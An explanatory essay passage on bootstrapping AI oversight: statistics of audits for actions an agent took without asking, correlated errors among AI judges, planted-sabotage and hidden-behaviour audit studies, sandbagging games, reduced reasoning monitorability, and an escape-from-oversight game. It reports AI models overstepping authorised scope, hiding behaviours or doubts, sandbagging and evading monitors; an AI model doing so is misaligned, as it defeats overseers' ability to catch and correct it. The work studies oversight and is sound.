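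The guarantee failed because it covered only science questions. The 4.7% in the example is the chance of drawing 29 good actions from a population in which at least one in ten is bad, and it applies only to the population sampled. If the engineers sampled database queries, they have evidence about next month's queries, provided those come from the same mix. They sampled no design choices, so the calculation puts no limit on how many of those are bad, however many queries they sample.

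A guarantee still has some value when a small share of the work is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent errs on at most 10% of the actions that resemble the sample, and 5% of its actions resemble nothing in it. Even if every unfamiliar action is wrong, the overall error rate is at most 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5%. The company could accept that if all errors were equally serious. But one bad database design may do more harm than a thousand bad queries, so a few errors that barely change the overall rate may cause most of the harm.

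The company would need a random sample of design choices with known outcomes to extend the guarantee to them, which would make them checkable cases. For cases that stay uncheckable, it has to assume that the agent behaves as it does in checkable ones. Experiments can make that assumption more or less plausible.

### Testing with answers the overseer does not have

Every experiment described so far changed the subject, but the overseer could have marked answers in the second subject as easily as in the first. An experiment would imitate the verification gap more closely if the experimenters knew the answers but kept them from the overseer, much as "weak-to-strong" experiments let a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

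The planted gaps of Trinh and colleagues could serve for this. Their list includes 247 contradictions. Experimenters could remove these from the overseer's copy, so that the overseer knows only about missing facts and ambiguous requests, and then train four copies of a model in different ways:

- The first gets no training in when to ask.
- The second gets rewards for questions about the gaps on the overseer's list, and neither reward nor penalty for questions about contradictions.
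- The third gets the same rewards, but loses 0.1 for each question about a contradiction, because the overseer thinks such questions are irrelevant.
- The fourth gets rewards from the complete list.

The experimenters would then count the contradictions each copy failed to ask about in new tasks. Suppose the first missed 60% of them and the fourth 20%. If the second missed 30%, it would have gained 30 of the 40 points possible with full knowledge, so three-quarters of the improvement would have carried over to gaps its overseer didn't know about. If the third missed 70%, mistaken penalties would have left it worse than no training. Developers could compare the second and third copies to decide whether to leave doubtful cases out of training or let overseers guess how to mark them.

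The test would need some tasks with no gaps, because an agent that asks about everything misses no gaps. Experimenters should compare the copies at the same number of needless questions. They would also need many cases, because a measured rate of 30% would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points with 1,000 contradictions, but only to within about 16 points with 30 contradictions.

A second version could test whether the agent doubts its own reasoning. The experimenters would choose difficult problems with known answers and let the untrained agent attempt each one 50 times, as Wang and colleagues did. The agent should ask for help with any problem it solved less often than the threshold. The overseers wouldn't see the answers to the hard problems and would train the agent only on easier ones they could mark themselves. Training might also make the agent better at the hard problems,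 so the experimenters would repeat the 50 attempts afterward and count how often it asked for help with those it still couldn't reliably solve.

Somebody would still know the answers in both versions, so neither would test a case where nobody does. But experimenters could vary how much the overseer knows, for example by running the first test with overseers who know about 80% of the gaps, then 50%, then 20%. If the agent kept asking about the hidden gaps at nearly the same rate, the software company would have some reason to expect sensible questions about database designs. If the rate fell steadily, the company could estimate how much its engineers need to know before it lets the agent decide when to ask.

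## Can AI-assisted audits find the questions an AI should have asked?

The software company could use experiments with hidden gaps to learn how its agent is likely to behave, but once the agent is doing real work, nobody has a list of the gaps. The company has to review actions the agent took without asking and decide which of them called for a question. Bootstrapping depends heavily on these audits, both to correct each agent and to decide when the next one can take on harder work.

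### How an audit works

Suppose the agent also tidies the customer database, and last quarter it took 100,000 actions without asking. In one, it merged two records with the same name and date of birth.

The company picks this action for review at random. It gives an AI reviewer the agent's log up to the merge but hides what happened afterwards, because an action can turn out well even when the agent should have asked. The reviewer argues as strongly as it can that the agent should have asked, because the records have different email addresses and the agent never looked at the order histories. A second reviewer argues that the agent didn't need to ask, because both records list the same bank card and 398 of 400 earlier merges with matching cards were correct.

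An engineer, or a model the engineers already trust, then decides whether the agent had good enough grounds to act alone. This doesn't require knowing whether the two records belong to the same person. If a wrong merge does as much harm as the bad database change in the earlier example, the agent should be more than 98% sure. Based on the earlier merges, its chance of being right was 99.5%, so the engineer rules that it was right not to ask. For a database design, the engineer would have no record of 400 similar choices and would have to rely much more on the two arguments.

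When the rulings are in, the company still has to estimate how many missed deferrals the audit overlooked.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's unasked actions is a missed deferral, or 100 in the quarter. If the engineers check 300 actions at random and judge every one correctly, the chance that all 300 are justified is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so they have a 26% chance of finding at least one missed deferral. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to check about 3,000 actions.

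Finding no missed deferrals in a sample of 300 still puts an upper limit of about 1% on the true rate, with 95% confidence. The calculation is the one used earlier for 29 correct actions, with 0.99³⁰⁰ equal to about 5%. (For any sample with no missed deferrals, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) But a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 missed deferrals in the quarter, ten times the actual number.

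The calculation also assumes that the engineers recognise every missed deferral they look at. The table shows what happens to an audit of 300 actions when they don't.

| Share of missed deferrals the engineers recognise | Chance of finding any, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Limit on the true rate if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 6% | 5.0% |

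An audit that finds nothing can't tell the engineers which row they are in.

AI reviewers can make the search more efficient by screening all 100,000 actions. Suppose they flag 2,000, including 80 of the 100 missed deferrals. One in 25 flagged actions is then a missed deferral, so a random sample of 300 should contain about 12. The other 20 missed deferrals are among the 98,000 unflagged actions, and the engineers would have to check nearly 15,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. The company should still check some unflagged actions, because otherwise it would learn nothing about what the reviewers overlook.

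AI developers already do roughly this. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors do most of the reviewing of AI research and development at the leading companies and pass possible problems to people. The monitors don't cover everything. Anthropic's assessment covers only its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI reports monitoring "most" deployment settings. Sampling the monitored actions reveals nothing about the unmonitored ones.

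Problems can also get lost after a monitor finds them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that later filters may discard flagged records before anyone reviews them. The software company would be tempted to add such a filter, since its engineers would see 24 false alarms for every missed deferral.

### Can people judge the cases?

The engineer in the example had to weigh an argument about an agent that she knew was usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how people do in a similar position. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated their confidence in each question's two possible answers, saw the answer and explanation of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model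 was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time.

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them a little to tell the two apart. But many participants found nothing that contradicted the model and treated this as evidence that it was right. Those who worked without further help got 74% of the questions right, the same as if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

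The other half of the participants also received questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% right, no better than those without the questions. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their null result covers only the simple methods they tried, on questions with two possible answers, and is weak evidence about whether AI-assisted oversight can work in general. They think the bias may be weaker where judging is easier, for example when the judges are experts. An engineer who audits her own company's database knows far more about it than a freelancer knows about surgery. But if the faults in a design choice would take six months to appear, she might spend an hour looking for an objection, find none, and become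 more confident in a bad decision.

A second reviewer who argues the other side may help. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes an earlier experiment with 192 people. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong. Overall, that half got 73% right, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the model alone.

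The researchers also reexamined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they asked the model nothing, and their chance of being right fell with each further exchange. Successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That works as long as the person knows things the model doesn't, but it wouldn't help anyone judge an agent that knew everything they did.

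Experience with human mistakes may not help much either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research will contain errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may struggle to recognise, and that reviewers will be under pressure to check a lot of research quickly. This is a prediction, although the essay notes that current models already make many errors in complex research.

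### How good are AI reviewers?

When a reviewer objects to an action, it has to identify what was wrong with the agent's grounds, so that the engineer can check the objection and the company can train on it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in models, using long answers to questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts had marked which answers were flawed and, for most of them, what the flaw was. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

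On most of the test sets, the best model identified the actual error in 69% to 87% of the flawed answers. On the medical questions, it identified 80% of the errors, compared with 34% for a single clinician. Some models were much better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at identifying the error.

One much harder set contained arguments that gave the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons, and the best model found the fault in only 40% of them. A wrong conclusion seems to be a useful clue that the reasoning needs another look, but the conclusions of these arguments were correct.

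An audit for missed deferrals will include many cases in which the agent guessed correctly instead of asking. If it merges two records on a guess and is right, the result gives the reviewer no clue that it should have asked. A company can avoid these hard cases by auditing only failures, but then it will miss the lucky guesses, and similar guesses may go wrong later.

The 40% should not be taken too literally. Human programmers found only 26% of these faults and often disagreed about what was wrong, so some of the cases may have been ambiguous. Another AI judged whether a model had found the right error, and many of the flaws in the wider collection were inserted on purpose. Newer models may well do better.

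### Estimating what nobody found

Two auditors can estimate how many missed deferrals remain by comparing what each of them found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the first catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in the second.

Suppose two auditors separately review the same actions. The first finds 40 missed deferrals and the second finds 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The second auditor therefore found half of what the first had found. If it finds half of all missed deferrals, its 30 imply a total of 60. In general:

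estimated total = (first auditor's finds × second auditor's finds) / finds in common

Here that is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The auditors have found 50 different missed deferrals between them, so about 10 should remain.

The method works only if the auditors' mistakes are independent. Suppose there are another 60 missed deferrals that neither auditor can recognise, because neither knows what happens when two people edit the same record at once. The true total is now 120, but the auditors find the same cases as before, so their estimate is still 60. They believe they have found 83% of the missed deferrals when they have found 42%.

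The estimate is also too low if some cases are merely harder for both auditors to find. Suppose there are 50 easy missed deferrals, of which each auditor finds 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each auditor finds 45 in total, and about 32.5 of these are found by both, so the estimate is about 62 when the true total is 100.

Human and AI auditors may make the same errors despite their differences. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast screening research in which tumours that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. It proposes that hospitals measure how often doctors and AI make errors on the same cases. Hospitals could do this only for cases where somebody can establish the right answer.

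### Do AI auditors share blind spots?

Researchers have good evidence that AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on thousands of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

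Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes overlapped more among more capable models. They studied 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

Models also mark similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). All nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

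This is awkward for bootstrapping because the obvious auditor for a new agent is its previous version. Kim and colleagues show that a weaker judge without an answer key is likely to mark answers wrong when it disagrees with them, so it underrates models that know more than it does. It also accepts any mistake it would have made itself. An older coding agent might therefore report that a newer one should have deferred on matters the newer agent understands well, and approve its actions on matters neither understands.

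Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models and worked out how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. The judges had to say which of two responses was better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

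n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models that were each given two styles of instructions. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, two judges would both be wrong on about 4.9% of cases, so each would share more than half of its errors with the other.

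Using a second auditor from another company doesn't seem to solve the problem. In these tests, leading models from different companies made errors about as similar as leading models from the same company did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge.

Weaker models are more independent. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open one, the average correlation was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models. The software company might therefore let strong models decide the cases and use a weaker one to estimate what they overlook.

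The company could get a more independent second check on its audit by using later failures, because this method doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Suppose that over the next six months, failures reveal 12 missed deferrals among actions the company had already audited, and the audit had caught only 3 of them. That suggests the audit catches about 25% of the missed deferrals that lead to visible failures. With only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 57%, and the method can't measure failures that stay hidden.

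### What auditors find when somebody has planted the faults

The company can measure a catch rate directly by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, has done this with monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into records of real agents' work. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

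In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested human auditors outside the companies' own review teams. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 corrupted versions meant to reach a wrong conclusion, with 33 planted flaws in total. The 25 auditors had AI assistants, complete records of the work and permission to rerun anything. They spent up to 90 minutes on each project, estimated the chance that it was corrupt, and made up to five guesses about what was wrong.

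The auditors could barely tell corrupted projects from honest ones. In pairs of audits, one of a corrupted project and one of an honest project, the auditor was more suspicious of the corrupted project 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The auditors fully identified a flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have, and partly identified it in another 9%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any auditor.

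Auditors who found one flaw often missed others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws. An engineer who finds one missed deferral in a piece of work shouldn't assume it's the only one.

With half credit for partial answers, a single human audit scored 22% on average, and combining all three to six audits of each project raised this to 47%. The gain would have been larger if every flaw had been equally easy to find and the auditors' errors had been independent. Four audits would then have scored about 63%, and five about 71%.

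The leading AI models probably did better than the people, though the differences could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, scored 37%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 33%, even though neither could run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human had found at all. This suggests that people and AIs miss somewhat different flaws, and that a company should use both people and AIs.

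False alarms were a serious problem. At a threshold that caught 51% of the corrupted projects, the auditors also flagged 31% of the honest ones. About half the projects in the experiment were corrupted. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were, about 1.6% of the projects that auditors thought more likely corrupted than not would actually be corrupted.

An ordinary missed deferral should often be easier to find than these flaws. The researcher was trying to hide the flaws and already knew the honest result, whereas an overconfident agent has no reason to hide that it forgot to check order histories. A single merge is also much simpler than a research project. But the auditors knew that half the projects were corrupt, which gave them more reason to keep looking than an engineer has when reviewing her two-hundredth justified merge. If the company's catch rate were also 17%, finding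 no missed deferrals in 300 actions would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%.

The result applies more directly to an agent that understates its doubts on purpose. There was some evidence that auditors found even fewer flaws when the researcher could choose which experiments to corrupt, as a strategic agent could.

### Auditing the agent itself

Auditors can question the agent to look for a general habit, such as never asking about simultaneous edits, instead of checking its actions one by one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58% of the time with the most useful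 tool. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all the tools was 22%.

Better evidence didn't always help the investigator make better guesses about a model's hidden behaviour. Some tools revealed features of the model that pointed almost directly to the behaviour, but the investigator failed to make the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to test an idea about a model's behaviour but hard to think of the right one.

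This weakens the argument that checking is easier than doing. The pharmacist had the five-drug interaction explained to her, but an auditor looking for missed deferrals often has to think of the danger first. That may take as much knowledge as the original work. The investigator in this test was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might have found more dangers.

AI assistance has a similar limit for human auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make AI systems fail in particular ways. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI assistance, but 35 of them never succeeded, with or without assistance.

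Other exercises have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests. It classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't hiding anything. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly. The researchers say they can't estimate a general detection rate from so few models and a single team.

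In an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on access to the training data, and that the team without it failed. This is encouraging for a company auditing its own agent, because the company has the training data and could search it for kinds of work on which the agent was never rewarded for asking.

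### Two cases from September 2026

Auditors catch more when they can read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites METR's finding that access to this reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. If the same figures applied to the software company's 100 missed deferrals, losing access would raise the number that go undetected from 20 to 48.

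OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the flagship model's reasoning has become less monitorable, so auditors can learn less from reading it. Critics of bootstrapping can cite this as an example of what they fear. Each new agent is supposed to be at least as open to checking as the last, but one of the best ways to check a model has become less effective on a more capable one.

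Defenders can reply that OpenAI measured the change and published it. A developer that knows its auditors see less can hold the model to a higher threshold for acting alone, or audit more of its actions. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 52%, a sample about one and a half times as large would restore the same limit on the rate of missed deferrals. A larger sample would be a reasonable response if auditors had become less likely to recognise each kind of missed deferral, but it would not help with the kinds they can recognise only from the model's reasoning.

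The second case is the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the model's planned release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent that goes beyond its authorised scope without asking has failed to defer when it should have.

Defenders see this as how the procedure should work. The developer tested the model, found that it overstepped, and held it back despite the commercial cost. Critics can point out that the fault appeared in a successor to a model OpenAI had already tested and released, so experience with one generation did not prevent it in the next. They can also say that the tests caught a failure common enough to notice and may have missed rarer ones.

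The case supports the defenders, who claim only that developers can find such faults in time to stop, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI's decision to hold the model back doesn't show what share of the model's oversteps the tests caught. OpenAI could estimate that share by planting known oversteps in the model's records and counting how many its reviewers noticed.

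## Do errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next?

An audit that overlooks some missed deferrals may still be good enough for bootstrapping, because the company audits every new agent and may catch them later. But if each generation adds to the missed deferrals it inherits faster than the audits remove them, the agents will defer less reliably as they become more capable.

### A model with invented numbers

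Let m be the share of cases calling for a question in which the current agent acts alone. When the company builds a more capable agent for harder work, the inherited misses grow by a factor g, and the new agent adds misses of its own, s. The company then audits the agent, finds a share c of all these misses (the catch rate), and removes them by retraining. The share that remains is:

next m = (1 − c) × (g × m + s)

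Suppose the agent misses 10% of the deferrals it should make, g is 1.5 and s is 2%. These figures are invented for illustration, and real ones could be very different. Before its audit, the next agent misses 1.5 × 10% + 2%, or 17%. If the audit catches 60% of those misses, 6.8% remain. At the same catch rate, the next two generations miss 4.9% and 3.7% after their audits, and the share eventually settles near 2%. If the audits catch only 20%, the share rises from 10% to 13.6%, then 17.9%, then 23.1%.

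Misses become less common from one generation to the next if (1 − c) × g is below 1, and more common if it is above 1. Like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, this is the number of misses that each existing miss leaves behind in the next generation. To make misses decline, the audits have to catch more than a third of them if g is 1.5, and more than two-thirds if g is 3.

A catch rate just above that threshold doesn't help much. At 40%, the misses stop growing only when they reach 12%, which is worse than the 10% the company started with. The company needs to catch about 41% to keep misses at 10%.

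It is also possible that g is below 1, because a more capable agent may understand the old billing script that its predecessor never looked at. If g were 0.8, the misses would settle at 10% with no audits at all. In these terms, Christiano's "basin" argument is that an AI that wants correction raises c by helping its overseers find its faults, and lowers g by keeping those faults out of its successor.

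### A record that improves while the agent gets worse

The catch rate may fall as the work gets harder. Suppose it drops from 60% to 15% over four generations, while the other numbers stay the same.

| Generation | Catch rate | Missed before the audit | Found by the audit | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 17.0% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 45% | 12.2% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 30% | 12.1% | 3.6% | 8.4% |
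| 4 | 15% | 14.7% | 2.2% | 12.5% |

The agent misses nearly twice as many deferrals after the fourth audit as after the first, yet each audit finds fewer missed deferrals than the last. Someone who sees only the audit reports will therefore think the agents are improving.

The catch rate can fall like this even if the auditors get no worse, because retraining doesn't remove the misses they can't recognise. Suppose they can't recognise a fifth of the original misses and a fifth of any new ones, and they catch 75% of the rest. The overall catch rate then drops from 60% at the first audit to 41%, 24% and 14% at the next three. By the end, the agent misses 14.2% of the deferrals it should make, and the auditors can't recognise nearly all of these misses.

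*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts the same pattern when AIs do alignment research. A company that knows its catch rate can correct for it. If the fourth audit in the table finds 2.2% and the company knows it catches only 15%, it can calculate that the agent started with about 14.7%. But the company would probably measure the catch rate with planted faults, and people plant only faults they can think of. In the example with two kinds of miss, those tests would show a steady catch rate of 75%. The fourth audit would find 2.4%, and the company would conclude that only 0.8% remained, when 14.2% actually did.

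### When every step has to succeed

In this model, a later audit can catch what an earlier one missed. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies "nested" oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The paper makes the harsher assumption that a failure at any step ruins the whole chain.

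They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to evade it, and rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_o and the evader's is E_e, the overseer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E_e − E_o)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below the evader wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another reviews the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. The researchers rated each model separately as an overseer and as an evader. They compared these ratings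 with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable evaders did not. This suggests that catch rates could rise as AIs improve, which is good news for bootstrapping. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the evader more than the overseer. But stronger evaders gained mostly by producing more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to get past the reviewer than one from a weak model.

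To analyse a chain, the researchers divide the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI into n equal steps and multiply the chances of success. If each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

Here G is the gap in general ability. D is the gap within the game, between the final AI's rating as an evader and the first overseer's rating as an overseer.

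Take a general gap of 400. If D is also 400, an overseer and an evader of the same general ability are evenly matched. If D is only 100, overseeing is the easier role, and an overseer would beat an equally capable evader about 85% of the time. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Number of steps | Evenly matched (D = 400) | Overseeing is easier (D = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
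| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 13% |

Splitting the climb in two makes each step easier in both cases. In the even match, the overseer's chance of winning each step rises from 9% to 24%, but it has to win twice, so its overall chance falls to about 6%. When overseeing is easier, the chance at each step rises from 36% to 64%, and the overall chance rises to about 41%. Ten steps are worse than two, because the overseer still has about a one in five chance of losing at each step.

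The defenders' argument for small steps therefore depends on their argument that checking is easier than doing. On this model, small steps make matters worse if checking is no easier.

Engels and colleagues also work out the extreme cases. When evading is much easier than overseeing, a single step is always best. When overseeing is far easier, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general ability. The chance of failure at each step is then tiny, so the total risk is roughly that chance times the number of steps. Until the best number is reached, adding steps lowers the total risk because the shorter steps reduce the risk at each step by more than the extra steps add.

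With a general gap of 400 and the best number of steps for each game, the theory gives success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the chance of success generally falls as the final AI gets stronger.

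These percentages are extrapolations. The researchers tested only single steps, with models from early 2025 or before, and the strongest model was just 274 points above the weakest. They also told the models to evade, and a model following that instruction may not behave like an AI that wants to evade. The relationship between success and the number of steps is probably more useful than the percentages.

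### Final failures and repairable ones

Whether errors accumulate depends largely on whether later steps can repair them. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of producing an agent with a serious fault. If no later step can repair the fault, the chance that the chain is still sound is 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty. If the company instead has a 50% chance of repairing a faulty agent at each later step, the chance that the current agent is sound levels off at 83% as the chain grows.

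Overconfidence about billing code looks repairable. An overconfident agent may audit its successor too leniently, but it has no reason to resist when a customer complains and engineers trace the problem. An agent that deliberately hides its doubts is closer to the case Engels and colleagues have in mind. Once the company trusts it as an auditor, it can approve successors that share its aims and can hide the evidence. The researchers acknowledge that in practice one step may depend on another in ways that "could compound or attenuate errors".

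They also consider what happens if an organisation has to repeat the whole process many times. If each round had a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, the organisation would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh round.

### Making a combination more reliable than its parts

Christiano saw in 2016 that his own plan had this kind of problem. Suppose an AI goes badly wrong on 1% of decisions, and developers combine ten of its decisions into a more capable system that fails if any one of them is bad. That system fails 9.6% of the time. Combining ten of those systems in the same way produces one that is more capable still but fails 63% of the time.

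He proposed to restore reliability with a separate procedure he called reliability amplification. Developers take three copies of the AI, let them discuss the decision, and have each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the developers choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being bad, exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time, and two or more are bad 0.03% of the time. If the two good copies always reject a single bad copy's proposal, the overall failure rate falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance of at least one failure in ten such decisions is 0.3%. If the good copies can't tell which proposal is bad, it wins a third of the time, and the failure rate stays at 1%, the same as with one copy.

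Christiano thought it plausible that developers could gain more reliability from voting than they lost by combining decisions, but he was far from certain. If they couldn't, he thought cascading failures might make it impossible to build a powerful, well-behaved AI out of weaker ones.

The procedure needs copies of roughly equal ability, because a much cleverer bad copy could persuade the others. The good copies must also be able to agree on one answer when several are acceptable and, for long projects, on a plan. If the coding agents vote to start on one copy's design and only that copy knows how to finish it, the others can't take over when that copy goes wrong.

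The most serious condition is that the copies' errors must be independent. Suppose that on changes involving simultaneous edits, each copy has a 60% chance of missing the danger. A majority of three will then miss it 65% of the time, so voting makes things slightly worse. Christiano treated making such cases rarer or harder to find as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. For deferral it may be the main problem, since AIs that share a blind spot will agree that there is nothing to ask about.

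Christiano also pointed out that some training automatically corrects for random errors. If an overseer gives the wrong rating 1% of the time, the average reward for an action changes by only about 1% of the scale, and the AI still learns to avoid very bad actions. This averaging doesn't help when an overseer gets the same kind of case wrong every time.

### Chains of real models

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested how much of a weak teacher's error a stronger student picks up, using models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers.

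The students nearly always did better than their teachers. The researchers measured how much the student closed the gap between the weak teacher and the properly trained large model. If the teacher scores 60%, the properly trained model 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed half the gap. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 closed about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% of it when the training also favored GPT-4's own confident answers over its teacher's.

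A student can outdo its teacher because it already learned much of what it needs in earlier training and uses the weak labels mostly to identify the task. This is a reason to think g could be below 1. But the students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, and they usually closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Of the tasks in the study, this prediction task seems closest to judging whether an AI should have asked for help.

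Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, with two intermediate-sized models between the first teacher and the final student. It clearly helped with chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. In early tests, it helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences. They suspect it helped with chess because a large gap between teacher and student did the most harm there.

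*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) later added a filter to the chain. The filter is a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The student learns only from the answers the filter rates most likely to be right.

The researchers started with a tiny model that solved 6.9% of a set of chess puzzles and worked up to one with 14 billion parameters, using each student as the next teacher. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that models of three sizes solved after different kinds of training.

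| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The filter helped the largest model far more than chaining alone, and adding chaining to the filter gained another four points. The chain even beat training on the same number of correct answers. The filter also changed which puzzles the student saw, which helps explain this result. When the researchers kept the puzzles the filter had chosen for the direct student but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the largest model still scored 43.6%.

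This is the best evidence that a chain can gain accuracy as it goes, and the gain encouragingly came from identifying when not to trust the teacher. But the researchers had to train the filter on puzzles with known solutions, and the software company has few solved database design problems. The filter worked on new questions of a familiar type but got worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

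Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result from chaining in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They first used reinforcement learning to make small models good at mathematics. A larger model then attempted problems, and a small expert scored each word or symbol it wrote. Every larger student became better than its smaller teacher. But the final student in every chain peaked at a lower score than a student of the same size taught directly by the smallest expert, even though the intermediate teachers in the chains outscored that expert on the test.

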